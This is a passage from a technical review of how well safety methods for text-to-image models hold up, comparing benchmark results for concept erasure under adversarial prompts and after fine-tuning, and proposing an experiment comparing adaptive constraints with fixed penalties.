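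On Stable Diffusion v1.4, nearly 90% of DUO's images for hostile prompts contained no detectable nudity. At the stronger of its two recommended settings, FID on ordinary captions was 13.6, almost the same as the original model's 13.5. Violence was harder to remove and had to be split into blood, suffering, guns and horror, with separate training on each before the results were merged. DUO blocked a smaller share of hostile prompts for violence than for nudity, and the stronger setting raised FID to 18.3.

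The 90% figure includes tests in which the attacker had access to the model's weights. In those tests, DUO often produced completely corrupted pictures, which count as successful defenses because they contain no nudity. A corrupted picture is a reasonable response to an attack, but counting it as a success means the rate doesn't measure whether the model can replace an unsafe picture with a good one.

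*M-ErasureBench* (2025), whose developers were testing other people's methods, measured how often a model still drew the concept it had supposedly unlearned.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

ESD lost more than half of its effect, while Receler lost none, probably because Receler's training includes adversarial prompts. This is good evidence that such training helps, but only against prompts like those in the benchmark. The model trained with Receler still generated the erased concept about one time in seven.

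The developers' own tests of the newer methods gave less consistent results. Hu and colleagues report that SafeText removed at least 98% of exposed body parts under three kinds of hostile prompts. They tailored only one of the three sets to the model under test, so the other two were less likely to expose weaknesses that the training had introduced. Jiang and colleagues report that Z-Erase reduced the nudity rate on 285 explicit prompts from 83.2% to 10.5%, but the rate was between 24.6% and 42.8% in four tests with hostile versions of the prompts.

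Hostile prompts therefore need their own limit, and developers have to update the set of these prompts as new kinds appear. Lamba and colleagues list robustness to hostile prompts among the field's open problems.

### Safety after further training

People who download an open model often fine-tune it, for instance to teach it an art style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether this unintentionally brings back erased content. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on other concepts. For example, after making a model unlearn 100 celebrities, they trained it on pictures of different celebrities.

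The group erased unsafe content from the models, specifically self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. It then tested them on I2P prompts with at least a 70% chance of producing an inappropriate image and counted the images that Q16 flagged.

| Method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Flagged after erasure | Flagged after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| EraseDiff | 31.7% | 87.6% |
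| SHS | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| ESD | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| UCE | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| SalUn | 84.0% | 87.2% |

The table omits the seventh method, SDD, because erasing the unsafe content left the model unable to generate any images. EraseDiff, SHS and ESD lost most or all of their effect, judging by the prompts' original likelihood of producing an inappropriate picture. UCE's rate of flagged pictures barely changed, but it was already about two-thirds. Only MACE had a fairly low rate that also lasted.

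The effect was even stronger for celebrities. ESD had reduced the share of recognisable portraits to 14%, and further training raised it to 95%. Some models also generated an erased object when prompted for something else, such as one that had unlearned cars but generated a car when prompted for an aeroplane.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear model. In this model, erasure changes the weights in certain directions. If later fine-tuning changes them in overlapping directions, some of the erased content returns, even if the new training images are unrelated to it.

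The experiment covered only erasure methods, so it doesn't show how well preference training or a constraint would last. It weakens AlignGuard's case for releasing only the merged weights, since ordinary fine-tuning might still undo part of the safety training. Companies that keep their models private face the same risk whenever they update a model after its safety training, but they can at least repeat the safety tests each time.

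### The missing comparison of constraints and penalties

No known study compares an adaptive constraint with a fixed penalty on the same harmful-content task for images. Khalafi's dual-training experiments constrained saturation and other aspects of style, and *PromptSafe* tested only different values of a fixed weight.

Z-Erase comes closest, because it adjusts a multiplier during training. But it limits the damage to other content instead of the harm. Let $L$ be the loss that measures how far the model's predictions for unrelated concepts have moved, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. After each training step, the multiplier changes by

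$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\beta\Big(\frac{L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{old}}}{\alpha}-\varepsilon\Big)$$

If the step caused more damage than the tolerance allows, the weight on preserving other content rises. Otherwise it falls, and the model can erase more aggressively. The limit applies to each step, so small amounts of damage can add up. With the group's settings of 1,000 steps and 0.001 for both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, the total damage allowed is roughly 0.001.

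This approach suits a developer who has decided how much quality to give up and wants as much safety as possible in return. It can't guarantee a harm rate of 1%. Jiang and colleagues say that fixed weights tend to either damage pictures or leave erasure incomplete, but their main ablations, which remove parts of the loss and vary $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, don't include a run with a well-chosen fixed $\lambda$.

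For chatbots, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares a penalty multiplier that moved between 3 and 10 with a fixed penalty weight of 30. The fixed weight kept all the answers within the safety limit but made many much less helpful, while the moving multiplier left many answers to hostile prompts unsafe. Because the fixed weight was at least three times as large, the test mostly shows the effect of a heavier penalty. A fixed weight of 6 might have performed much like the multiplier.

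A fair experiment for images would use the same recent open generator, prompts and frozen cost model for every run. One group of runs would train on the reward minus a fixed-weight penalty, and the other would use the same algorithm with a multiplier and a limit of 1%. Both groups should get the same total computing time, including tuning. With six runs each, for example, the first group could search for the best penalty weight, and the second could adjust the multiplier's learning rate and the batch size.

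The testers should then use detectors that played no part in training, and have people check a sample of the pictures. The earlier figure of about 4,700 pictures per model would be a sensible sample size. They should compare picture quality between models with nearly the same harm rate, since otherwise the stricter model would look worse simply for being stricter. They should also report results separately for ordinary, borderline and hostile prompts, and repeat the measurements after some unrelated fine-tuning.

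A second stage would apply both procedures, without retuning, to a generator that initially produces far more unsafe pictures. The theory predicts that the old fixed weight will miss the limit and the multiplier will adapt. Adding separate limits for gore and hateful symbols would test whether the multiplier's advantage grows with the number of limits.

If both methods gave equally good pictures at a 1% harm rate, the constraint would save tuning time but wouldn't produce a better model. If the constrained model gave better pictures, that would suggest it can reach trade-offs that no fixed weight can. If the new detectors flagged 3% of pictures as unsafe where the cost model had flagged 1%, improving the cost model would matter more than which method is used.
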